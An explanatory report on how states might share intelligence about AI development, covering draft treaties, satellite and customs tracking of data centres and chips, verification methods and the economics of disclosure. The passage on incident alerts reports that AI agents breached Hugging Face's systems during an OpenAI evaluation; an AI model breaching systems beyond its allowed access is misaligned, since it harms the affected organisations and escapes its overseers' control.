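# Sharing Intelligence on AI Development Between States: Transparency, Secrecy and Accountability

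## What an intelligence-sharing regime for AI would be

An intelligence-sharing regime for artificial intelligence (AI) would be a standing arrangement under which nearly all states tell each other, or a common organisation, what they know about AI development. They would share information about their own laboratories and data centres, as well as information about other countries', some of it gathered by spying. No such regime exists as of December 2026, though a research institute has drafted a treaty with most of the necessary parts, and the UN Secretary-General has asked states to begin discussing a much looser arrangement.

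States would share intelligence on AI because none of them can see everything its rivals are doing. Suppose a government caps the size of the AI systems that its companies may train, or holds back a line of research that it thinks dangerous. The cap costs money and may weaken the country's military position, and it may achieve little if rivals carry on, so the government wants to know what they are doing. A satellite can photograph the roof of a data centre but not the program running underneath. A small country's customs service may notice a shipment of chips that a great power's spies have missed. With only partial information, governments suspect one another. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) expect the two leading AI powers, China and the United States, each to assume that the other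 is hiding chips.

In government, intelligence usually means information that a government gathers about others, openly or secretly, and analyses to make its own decisions. Because it is meant to serve one country, a proposal to share it with 190 other governments is odd.

### Four kinds of information

States in such a regime would share several kinds of information, and would have different reasons for sharing each.

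A declaration is a state's formal report about its own AI facilities, chips or projects. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a member would have 120 days to submit a register of every sizeable cluster of AI chips, giving the location, the type and number of chips and, where possible, their serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar arrangement alongside the START I treaty of 1991, when they agreed to exchange coordinates and site diagrams for their strategic arms. Declarations are weak on their own because each state writes its own and can leave out what it wants to hide.

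An incident alert is a warning from one government to others about a serious event involving an AI system. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating them. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI examined the case and found in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that a local failure could spread across national boundaries. If the agents had breached a foreign bank, that country's government would have wanted to know within hours. Alerts probably require less trust than anything else on this list, since sender and receiver tend to fear the same event. The Paris Call of November 2026 and work on an incident channel between the United States and China both deal with such alerts.

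States gather intelligence about one another from human sources, public records, and what treaties call national technical means, which are a state's own tools for watching others from outside, such as satellites and signals interception. This intelligence can expose what a state's declaration leaves out. States guard it closely because sharing an intercepted message reveals something about how they obtained it.

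The regime would also share the findings of a central body, the international organisation that would receive, analyse and pass on members' information. These findings would be judgements rather than raw information. The body's analysts might compare one state's chip register with another state's satellite pictures and a third state's export records, and report that they are inconsistent. A member with no satellites of its own would depend almost entirely on such findings, so it would care a good deal about who the analysts were and what evidence they had seen.

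These kinds of information are more useful together. Suppose a state declares forty data centres, and a neighbour's satellite finds another building with the power lines and cooling plant of a data centre. The image suggests a breach only when compared with the declaration. The draft would require members to keep every sizeable cluster at a declared site, so nobody would have to prove what the chips inside were doing.

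### Verification, compute and chips

Verification means checking whether a state's declarations are true and whether it keeps the rules. It includes intelligence, but also inspections, meters, seals and interviews to which the inspected state has consented. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of whether it could work for AI, and it makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. It concludes that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology, and could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would put narrow-purpose checking hardware into data centres and add a special facility, inspected by both sides, that would run tests on one side's secret data while keeping the data private. The study is much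 less hopeful about detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive settings such as weapons, where the political obstacles are severe. Aaron Scher is an author of both this study and the draft agreement, so the two are not quite independent evidence that verification is feasible.

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to build a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual arithmetic steps. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. They would have preferred to set limits by what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they use compute instead.

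A fixed ceiling on compute is an imperfect limit on AI ability because algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. After a year under the same ceiling, developers could therefore do what would previously have taken roughly three times as much compute. Scher and colleagues propose restricting research into better algorithms as well, but that research is much harder to monitor than a data center.

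AI chips are the specialised processors that do this calculation. Outsiders have a better chance of counting them than any other part of AI, because frontier development needs thousands of them, they are expensive, and few firms can make them. No sharp line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so Scher and colleagues measure the capacity of a whole cluster. Their unit is the H100, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. Under their proposal, any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared and monitored facility.

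The limit on the size of unmonitored clusters makes the limit on training harder to evade. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring would have to run for about two years to reach the banned level of 10<sup>24</sup>.

### What "near-universal" means

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a fair standard for near-universal membership. It has 193 parties, according to If Anyone Builds It, a website that accompanies a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has 191, but India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and acquired nuclear weapons, and North Korea signed, left and acquired them too.

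The argument for wide coverage in AI is that one capable state outside the agreement can continue development alone, in which case the restraint of all the others only buys time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped frontier development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China stopped together but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably reach the same point in a couple of years. These are rough guesses, and the gap between countries could change, but the argument holds even if the numbers are quite wrong.

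That argument concerns a halt. A regime that only shared information would tolerate absences better, because members could still watch a non-member from outside and share what they find, as the draft encourages. But it would still need the states most important to AI development. A regime of 190 states without the United States and China would look close to universal but miss most frontier development. Taiwan is an even harder case, because it makes most of the world's AI chips but its disputed status keeps it out of many treaties. Scher and colleagues point to a precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the non-proliferation treaty, yet it admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency through a three-way arrangement with the agency and the United States.

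### The fullest draft so far

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, wrote the most complete text for a regime of this kind. The text aims for far more than sharing information, because the institute wants to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until people know how to do so safely. The institute accepts that this could take decades. Its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction.

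The draft has two versions. The September 2025 version, on the book's website, would create a new international agency modelled on existing treaty organisations. The November 2025 version, by Scher and colleagues from the institute's technical governance team, replaces the agency with a coalition led by the United States and China.

| | September 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | International Superintelligence Agency | Coalition led by the United States and China |
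| Assembly of all members | Conference of the Parties, one vote each | None among its organs |
| Executive Council | 15 seats: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China at first, with room for others |
| Council decisions | Mostly by majority | By consensus, with a veto for each member over the technical staff |
| Technical staff | Technical Secretariat | Coalition Technical Body |
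| Regular budget | All parties contribute | Executive Council members contribute |

Scher and colleagues defend the change by arguing that no agreement would work without the two leading AI powers, and that a text few parties can amend is easier to adapt as the technology changes. But the change would reduce every other state's influence. A middling country that would have had a vote in the conference and a chance of an elected seat could, in the later version, only hope for an invitation to the council's discussions. The two leading powers would also have privileged access to what the staff learn.

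Both versions give the technical staff a division for "Information Consolidation", which is the closest written proposal to the central body of an intelligence-sharing regime. In the November text, the division would receive members' declarations and information their intelligence services had gathered independently, and it would maintain confidential channels for whistleblowers. Members would promise not to interfere with, or hide things from, each other's national technical means. The Executive Council could approve a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site at another member's request.

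Many people reject the premise of a halt. The heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, which is much less restrictive than a ban that might last decades. Donald Trump, the US president, played down the risks of AI in September 2026, according to CNA's *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* (2026), and in the same month gathered technology executives to sign an agreement that rests mainly on self-regulation. Scher and colleagues acknowledge serious drawbacks to their own proposal, including the loss of useful AI capabilities, the end of the American lead, leaks of sensitive information through verification and some added risk of authoritarian abuse. They also concede that the political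 will for their agreement does not exist.

The arrangements for sharing information can be judged separately from the halt. A register of chips and an office that compares members' reports would be just as useful to states that wanted only to know about each other's largest training runs, and Scher and colleagues suggest beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures roughly like these. However, governments would risk fewer secrets to expose a hidden cluster under a milder agreement, where it may be only a reporting violation, than under a ban, where it is an emergency.

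### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

On 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists his proposals: shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot do these things alone. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation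 to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

Of the four kinds of information, the call covers alerts, touches on declarations and leaves room for a central body's findings. The reported list includes nothing about what states learn about each other in secret. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so a successor will have to carry the proposal through its year.

The framework could build on two UN bodies that the General Assembly created in August 2025: the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss what to do about it. The panel has 40 experts who serve in their personal capacity. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that the vote to appoint them was 117 to two, so more than seventy of the UN's 193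 members voted neither way. The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026, days before the dialogue first met in Geneva. The UN process has much broader participation than any other, and Guterres said that 111 of the countries taking part in Geneva had never joined any discussion on AI before.

The UN's AI panel examines AI development in much less depth than an intelligence-sharing regime would. Tech Policy Press' *UN Reaches Consensus on AI* describes its task as a yearly assessment that synthesises existing research, which is different work from weighing secret reports about a particular data centre. A July 2025 draft of the founding resolution, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), also kept the panel out of military matters. An intelligence-sharing regime could hardly do the same, since the same chips can serve a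 hospital or an army. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues that such panels lose authority when they fail to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy. Accusing named states would strain that balance far more than surveying published research does.

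National AI safety institutes, the government offices that test advanced models, have a network that began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's institute, AISI, lists ten members, not including China: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

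The network works on testing methods. Its first guidance document, finished around a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, covers topics such as choosing benchmarks and making test results comparable between laboratories. If states ever did exchange findings about particular models, they would need that groundwork, because an institute can make little use of a warning from another that measures differently. The members have also started to ask how much evaluators should tell each other. Canada's institute argues for being as open as possible about a test's purpose and method, while withholding details that could help an attacker, such as test data on biological or cyber weapons.

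## What governments can find out about each other's AI projects

A government's testing institute can examine a foreign AI model only if the developer releases it or hands it over. For anything else, the government has to rely on what its analysts can photograph, count, intercept or hear from sources. Most of the public evidence on how well this works comes from researchers who use commercial satellite images and open records. Intelligence agencies have spies and better satellites, so a great power can probably learn more than the public studies suggest. The studies are a fair guide to what a small country without such agencies could learn by itself.

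### Data centres from above

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tests what ordinary daylight images can show. Its author, a trained imagery analyst, chose one site under construction and one in operation.

The site was a 100-megawatt (MW) data centre under construction in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with about the power demand of 90,000 American homes. The analyst compared images from May 2024 to November 2025 with announcements by the builder, Khazna. Khazna said in October 2024 that it had broken ground, and an image from the day before shows disturbed earth along the outline of the site. In April 2025 it said that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steel seems to have neared completion only in August. Khazna may have meant something else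 by "steel structures", according to the study. Still, a foreign government that relied on the press release could have misjudged progress by about four months.

The site in operation was Colossus, the data centre of the American company xAI in Memphis, Tennessee. The analyst identified the main hall, substations, cooling units and gas turbines, and compared them with public documents. xAI had permits for 15 turbines. Photographs from an aeroplane in April 2025 showed 35, and after public complaints the company began to remove the extra ones. A satellite image from October showed 12. Estimates of the site's power, based on its cooling equipment, ranged from 200 to 500 MW. The published figure was 300 MW.

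Both sites were public knowledge before the analyst looked at them. According to the study, even very large data centres may look too generic for anyone to find from scratch, and it recommends satellite pictures mainly for following construction at known sites. That is less than a government hunting for a secret project would want, but it would be quite useful in a regime where states declare their data centres, since the first task would be to check whether a declared building exists and is about the right size.

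Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, does similar work on a much larger scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers get from a photograph to a number of chips:

1. They learn of a site from news, company statements, social media or earlier research, and search the area in satellite images. An AI data centre has cooling equipment outside or on the roof, rows of backup generators and, nearly always, a substation. Warehouses and factories rarely have all three.
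2. They count the cooling units and measure the fans. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products, converts these into cooling capacity. Dividing by an allowance for the heat from other equipment gives the power available to the computers.
3. They divide that power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers and networking, to get the number of chips.

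The second step can be very accurate, but it can also produce large errors. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each implied 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in a permit. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size. Epoch AI estimates that 80 percent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure.

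The third step is weaker because nobody can see which chips are inside, so the researchers usually infer the type from what the owner was buying at the time. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) cite an estimate that chips deliver about 1.6 times more computing per watt each year. At that rate, an analyst who misjudged the chips' age by two years would get computing power wrong by a factor of about 2.5, even with a perfect estimate of electrical power.

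Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* applies the method to a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia. The images show water vapour above some towers, cars parked outside one building, and blurred colours on the cooling fans, which suggest that the fans were turning. From these and other clues, it concludes that three buildings were running, with 170 MW of power and computing capacity equal to about 81,000 H100s. The number of chips depends on several assumptions as well as on what the images show, including a reported figure for how full the racks in the area are.

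### How much of the world the map covers

Epoch AI's map began in November 2025 with 13 large American sites. At that point it covered an estimated 15 percent of the AI computing power that manufacturers had delivered worldwide, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts coverage at 44 percent across 86 sites for September 2026, and by 3 December Epoch AI put it at 46 percent. The 90 percent confidence interval for the latest figure is 30 to 79 percent, so the map could be missing anywhere from about a fifth to 70 percent of the world's capacity.

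The missing part is not necessarily secret, because the researchers mostly start with the biggest sites and leave out most of those that opened before 2024. But coverage is very uneven between countries. Globaïa's *The Build-out* notes that only three of the 86 sites were Chinese. The US Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese computing as lower bounds and leaves China out of a chart of planned construction because it has too little information. Local permits are among the best sources on American sites, but in other countries they are often not online.

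Satellite images can also miss smaller sites. Epoch AI acknowledges that it may miss many data centres below 100 MW, which together could hold a significant amount of computing power. The Federation of American Scientists likewise limited its study to sites of at least 50 to 100 MW. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s need only about 6 MW, which they consider too little to reveal a site. At the same power per chip, a cluster at the draft agreement's threshold of 16 H100s would draw about 20 kW, roughly a five-thousandth of 100 MW. Satellite images could therefore help to police only the largest of the clusters that members would have to declare.

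### Heat and electricity

Thermal images record heat instead of light, so they might show whether a finished data centre is running. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a working site may stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips and cooling run constantly. The Federation of American Scientists proposes testing this on images from HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026 that can pick out details of 3.5 metres, but it did not run the test itself. Even if the method works, the images would not show what the chips are computing.

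Electricity records could show how much power a site draws, or at least how much it has ordered. At Colossus, the local utility published the capacity of two substations, and the Federation's analyst inferred from the size of a third that it could supply about 150 MW. The utility's announcement confirmed this. A foreign government would seldom have such documents, though it might learn something from surveillance of power lines and generators.

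Large AI data centres also typically use less power than their capacity, averaging 60 to 80 percent of it, according to Epoch AI. Heavy power use is weak evidence that a data centre is running AI. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that about 500 data centres worldwide had more than 10 MW of capacity in 2023, and that over 80 percent of the data centre industry's electricity went to work other than AI.

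### Chips, customs and money

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking AI chips to searching for data centres, though they recommend monitoring data centres as well. Developers can spread a training run over several sites, so a regime might have to account for clusters too small to spot from above. Chips are also closer to what an agreement would regulate, and fewer than 20 plants make the necessary ones. Most data centres contain no AI chips, and some run a government's classified networks, so inspecting all of them would cause great offence and yield little information.

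Analysts can use company accounts to estimate how many AI chips exist. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes a database built from earnings reports, company disclosures and the work of industry analysts. Customs records help show where the chips went. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China makes itself.

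Two countries' customs records of the same trade should roughly agree, so a large gap can suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The smuggling is an inference from the records, although other evidence supports it.

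Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how many chips reached China in breach of American export controls. One method adds up allegations from indictments and newspaper investigations, then corrects for false reports and cases nobody noticed. The other multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the amount each seems to sell. The combined central estimate is equivalent to 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of China's total AI computing power.

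This range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of the smuggling has come to light. The researchers assume between 10 and 80 percent. They base their middle value of about 25 percent partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may or may not resemble chip smuggling. So a government that wanted to know how much computing power China had at the end of 2025 would have been very uncertain, even though chips are supposed to be the easiest part of AI to count.

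Procurement and ownership records give firmer evidence, but about far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found contracts under which Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It also traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through other Asian countries to Hong Kong and China. C4ADS is almost certain that its totals are too low, because it counted only chips that the documents name.

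Spending is another source of evidence. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, so a 100 MW site would cost nearly $4 billion. A government might notice the loans, construction contracts or orders for specialised parts, and infer that somebody was building something large, and perhaps who. It would still have to guess the purpose, because a bank's cloud provider and a weapons laboratory could make the same purchases.

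### What stays inside the building

A government may know where a foreign data centre is, how much power it uses and roughly how many chips it contains, but still not know whose project it is looking at. AI companies rent much of their computing power from cloud providers, and the terms for a particular building are often secret. Epoch AI's *Overview* of its data on chip ownership notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. An Epoch AI researcher admits to having no great estimate of how much computing power each company uses, even for well-known American ones. The figure for OpenAI starts from the company's own disclosure of its total power capacity.

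The workload is harder still to identify. The same chips can train a new model, answer customers' questions with an old one or run scientific simulations, and these look much alike from outside. Detailed measurements of power draw can help distinguish training from everyday use, but someone has to take them on site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), argues that such measurements are too coarse to verify rules on particular kinds of development.

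A researcher can find a better training method and use it in the next run on the same chips, without any new construction. At the threefold yearly gain assumed in the draft agreement, a government that counted a rival's chips perfectly but assumed two-year-old methods would underestimate about ninefold what the rival could do with those chips.

An unreleased model is equally hard to see, because it is a set of files. Outsiders may not learn that it exists until its effects show. Baker and colleagues suggest watching for economic, scientific or military advances that AI might explain, but note that these could come late, especially if a developer uses the model only for its own research. They also doubt that analysts could quickly tell such an advance from ordinary progress.

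Open publications help a little. A technical paper shows what its authors chose to reveal, and its contributor list shows who worked on the model. An analyst who reads several years of papers can infer which research groups are growing and notice when a well-known scientist has stopped publishing. But the work a rival would most like to know about is often unpublished.

Intercepting messages and breaking into computers can in principle reveal a project's code, test results and plans for the next model. Of the sources listed here, only these methods and human informants can show what developers intend. But nobody has published a study of how well these methods work against AI projects. Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear and add that third parties find such evidence hard to check. An intercepted message also contains only what someone chose to write or say, so analysts have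 to infer whether, for example, an engineer's boast about a new model was true.

### People

Frontier AI still takes many people to develop, so a large secret project would need hundreds of people to keep quiet. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 researchers. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the papers on three well-known models and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out builders, maintenance staff and suppliers, who could also notice a violation.

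Inspectors could interview such people, or wait for them to come forward. Article X of the September 2025 version of the draft treaty would protect employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers who report a violation in good faith, along with relatives and associates who help them or are in danger as a result. Members would have to prevent any retaliation, including dismissal, prosecution and the cancelling of visas, and mistreating a whistleblower would itself violate the treaty. Confidentiality agreements would not bind anyone making a protected report. The new agency would run secure channels that people could use anonymously, and members would offer asylum and safe passage to whistleblowers and their families.

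A government could object that these clauses reward its citizens for defecting. The article offers "protections, incentives, and assistance" without saying whether the incentives include money, but asylum abroad is itself a considerable reward. The protection also covers people who report to a member state instead of the agency. It would therefore cover a Chinese engineer who took evidence of a violation to American intelligence, or an American who took it to Beijing, which most states would call espionage. Even a state with no violations to report could lose legitimate secrets, because an engineer who takes evidence of a suspected violation abroad may take many of those secrets too.

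Baker and colleagues describe a more cooperative design that would weaken the objection. A state would agree in advance on a narrow set of questions. Employees could confidentially see some of what their employer had told the inspectors, and would meet the inspectors regularly, so that a meeting would not mark anyone out as an informer. Financial rewards are optional. The inspected state would have to accept a good deal, and nobody knows how well the design would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. There may also be fewer potential witnesses as AI systems take over more of the work.

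### Combining the sources

No single source on this list is reliable, but several together can be much better. Take an undeclared project and three ways of noticing it, with chances of 30, 40 and 50 percent in a given year. (The numbers are invented.) If the methods are independent, the chance that all three miss the project is the product of their separate chances of missing it:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21

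So at least one of them notices it with a probability of 79 percent, although the best method on its own manages only 50.

Independence is a strong assumption. All three methods might instead depend on the same clue, such as a large order for cooling equipment, which analysts use to decide where to point a satellite, which customs files to open and whom to question. If the clue turns up in 60 percent of years, the methods must succeed in 50, 67 and 83 percent of those years to keep the same overall chances. All three then miss the project in about 3 percent of the years with the clue and in every year without it, so the combined chance of detection falls to 58 percent. In the extreme case, where the two weaker methods detect the project only when the strongest does, they add nothing and the combined chance is 50 percent.

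A second year of searching would also raise the chance of finding a site, from 79 percent to about 96 percent, if each year's results were independent. But a method that missed a site this year because the site is too small will probably miss it next year too.

Public sources on AI projects often rely on the same evidence. Epoch AI warns that its two estimates of smuggling may partly rest on the same chips, which investigators saw once as they left the legal supply chain and again on sale in China. The Federation of American Scientists' analyst helped to label Epoch AI's images of Colossus, and the Federal Reserve's charts of AI computing use Epoch AI's data. An official who found the same site in all three sources might think that three had confirmed it independently when only one had. An intelligence-sharing regime would run the same risk whenever several members passed on a report from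 a single intelligence service.

### What states could check now, and what needs research

Three reports from 2024 and 2025 examine how far such methods could support an international agreement. They come from a small field. Aaron Scher is an author of two of them, and Baker and colleagues thank Scher and Ben Harack, lead author of the third, for comments. The table compares the two that cover the methods most systematically.

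| Method | Scher and Thiergart: feasibility and time to set up | Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, daylight and thermal | High, under a year | A supplement only |
| Financial intelligence or audits | High, under a year | A supplement only |
| Spies, whistleblowers and interviews | High, under a year | Readiest for use, but of unclear reliability |
| Re-running parts of a declared training run | Medium, 1 to 5 years | Technical problems remain unsolved |
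| Secure monitoring devices added to chips | Medium, 2 to 5 years | Possible on existing chips, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Tamper-proof chips | Medium, 1 to 5 years | Severe security problems; states may have to replace existing chips |

The reports disagree less about satellites than the table suggests. Scher and Thiergart rate a method's feasibility as "high" when they know of no major technological hurdle to using it. Baker and colleagues ask whether a method could settle any part of the question by itself, and satellite images could not. Scher and Thiergart also assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call this assumption very optimistic and report low confidence in most of their ratings.

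According to both reports, the harder methods should show what the chips are computing, which outside observation does not reveal. A data centre could, for example, keep records of its training runs and let inspectors repeat small pieces of them on computers that both sides trust. If the results match, the records are probably accurate. The inspectors would not need to take away the model or the data. Sensors would check that the declared work accounts for all the computing the chips could have done. For precise results, states might need to make and install a sensor for every chip, which would mean millions of sensors.

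Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually have six largely independent layers of checks, three technical and three relying on people. They expect the technical layers to remain open to cheating until research makes substantial progress. In early 2025, they found that most of the specific research problems were getting little or no attention. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about timing and estimate a few years for rules on data centres.

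Scher and Thiergart argue that states need not wait for some verification technologies to be developed, because physical access can often replace them. If inspectors can enter a data centre, count the chips and leave cameras behind, they do not need chips that can securely report their own location. States could begin such inspections almost immediately if they were willing to let the inspectors in.

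## Why states reveal or hide their own AI work

A state that keeps inspectors out of its data centres makes other governments suspect it has something to hide. A well-known argument in economics holds that such suspicion should lead nearly everyone to disclose what they have. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981, about sellers and their customers. Governments still keep a great deal secret because several of the argument's assumptions don't hold for them, especially for AI.

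### Why silence ought to fail

*Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) explains that the firm with the most favourable information has a strong incentive to disclose it. Customers then conclude that any silent firm has something worse to report. So the firm with the second most favourable information discloses too, and this continues until no firm can protect itself by staying silent.

Suppose five states have promised to declare all their AI chips, but have hidden 0, 10,000, 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000 of them. Everyone knows these figures, but not which state hid how many. While all five stay silent, outsiders suspect each of hiding the average, 20,000. The state that hid none therefore lets outsiders in to confirm it. The average for the other four rises to 25,000, so the state that hid 10,000 is better off disclosing that. The next two disclose for the same reason, and everyone then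 knows that the last state hid 40,000.

This works only if disclosure does a state no other harm. Suppose visitors would also see other secrets, and that this would harm a state as much as being suspected of hiding 18,000 chips. The state with no hidden chips still opens up. The state with 10,000 would reduce the number it is suspected of hiding from 25,000 to 10,000, but this gain of 15,000 is smaller than the harm. It stays silent, as do the three states hiding more, and outsiders can't tell the four apart.

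The argument also assumes that the audience can check what a state tells it. A state can prove that it has a data centre by showing it to inspectors, but it has no comparable way to prove that it has no others. Outsiders also cannot assume that a silent government is withholding information, because it may have little idea what its companies are training on rented computers.

The sender may also not know what its audience would like to hear, which is the subject of the CLS Blue Sky Blog article. News of a huge new training cluster might reassure an ally and alarm a neighbour, so there is no obvious "best news" to start the chain of disclosures. Disclosure is also riskier for a state than for a seller, whose disappointed customers can only refuse to buy. A rival government can copy a method, speed up its own programme or attack the data centre.

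### Enough openness, but not too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states rarely agree to limit arms because inspections can make them more vulnerable to attack. Inspectors who look for banned weapons also see other things, such as weak points in a base's defences. Both sides could save money by limiting an arms race. Fear of secret cheating doesn't fully explain why they so rarely do, because a state could always allow enough inspection to make cheating impossible to hide.

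In one model, one state may arm in secret while another watches and can respond by going to war or building up its own arms. Greater openness makes cheating easier to detect, but it also improves the watching state's prospects in a conflict. A deal therefore needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that the watching state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal.

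A simplified version with invented numbers shows how both conditions can hold, or fail to. Let *p* be the chance that inspectors catch a violation, which rises as the state opens up. A state would gain 60 by training a banned model undetected and lose 40 if caught. Cheating doesn't pay if

40*p* ≥ 60(1 − *p*), or *p* ≥ 0.6

Keeping the deal is worth 40 to the inspectors' government. Breaking it, and using what the inspectors saw for sabotage or an attack, is worth 50*p*. That government keeps the deal if

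50*p* ≤ 40, or *p* ≤ 0.8

Any level of openness that gives a detection chance between 60 and 80 percent will therefore work. If the data centre is instead inside a military base, the same inspections would also reveal air defences. If breaking the deal is then worth 100*p*, the upper limit falls to 40 percent, and no level of openness works because any inspections thorough enough to deter cheating would also invite an attack.

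Coe and Vaynman conclude from their full model that if inspections exposed nothing except violations, the two states could always reach a deal, however great the temptation to cheat, because they could keep raising the chance of detection. Whether they can reach one therefore depends heavily on which other secrets are kept near the thing being limited. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear material, which takes a few large plants, with a ban on making it into weapons, which a state could do quickly at any of many military bases. In AI, a limit on very large training runs resembles the ban on production, while a limit on research into better algorithms looks more like the ban on weapon-making, since a small team could do such research almost anywhere.

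Their historical cases are quite persuasive. Iraq suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspections because it believed the United States would use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. In 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded that the programmes were continuing, based almost entirely on presumption, since Iraq had hidden such work before. The analysts wrongly inferred the worst from Iraq's silence, much as Grossman and Milgrom's customers would have done.

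Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France refused to rely on arms limits without inspections. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count without permission. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside. Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms races in the three settings they studied account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. But officials who dislike a treaty for other reasons may cite security as a convenient objection, so the records may overstate how much it mattered.

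In a later book, Vaynman also argues that uncertainty about a rival's domestic politics, such as after a change of leader, can make agreements possible. States that used to rely on informal understandings may hedge with a lightly monitored agreement, while those that expected deception may risk one with intensive verification.

States could ease the trade-off for AI by keeping other secrets away from their AI work. Scher and Thiergart recommend building AI data centres apart from military installations and from ordinary data centres. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes another approach, in which devices attached to chips could prove that a training run met agreed requirements without revealing its technical details or exact test results. The devices would provide no information about data centres that didn't have them, so a state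 might still suspect its rival of running a secret one.

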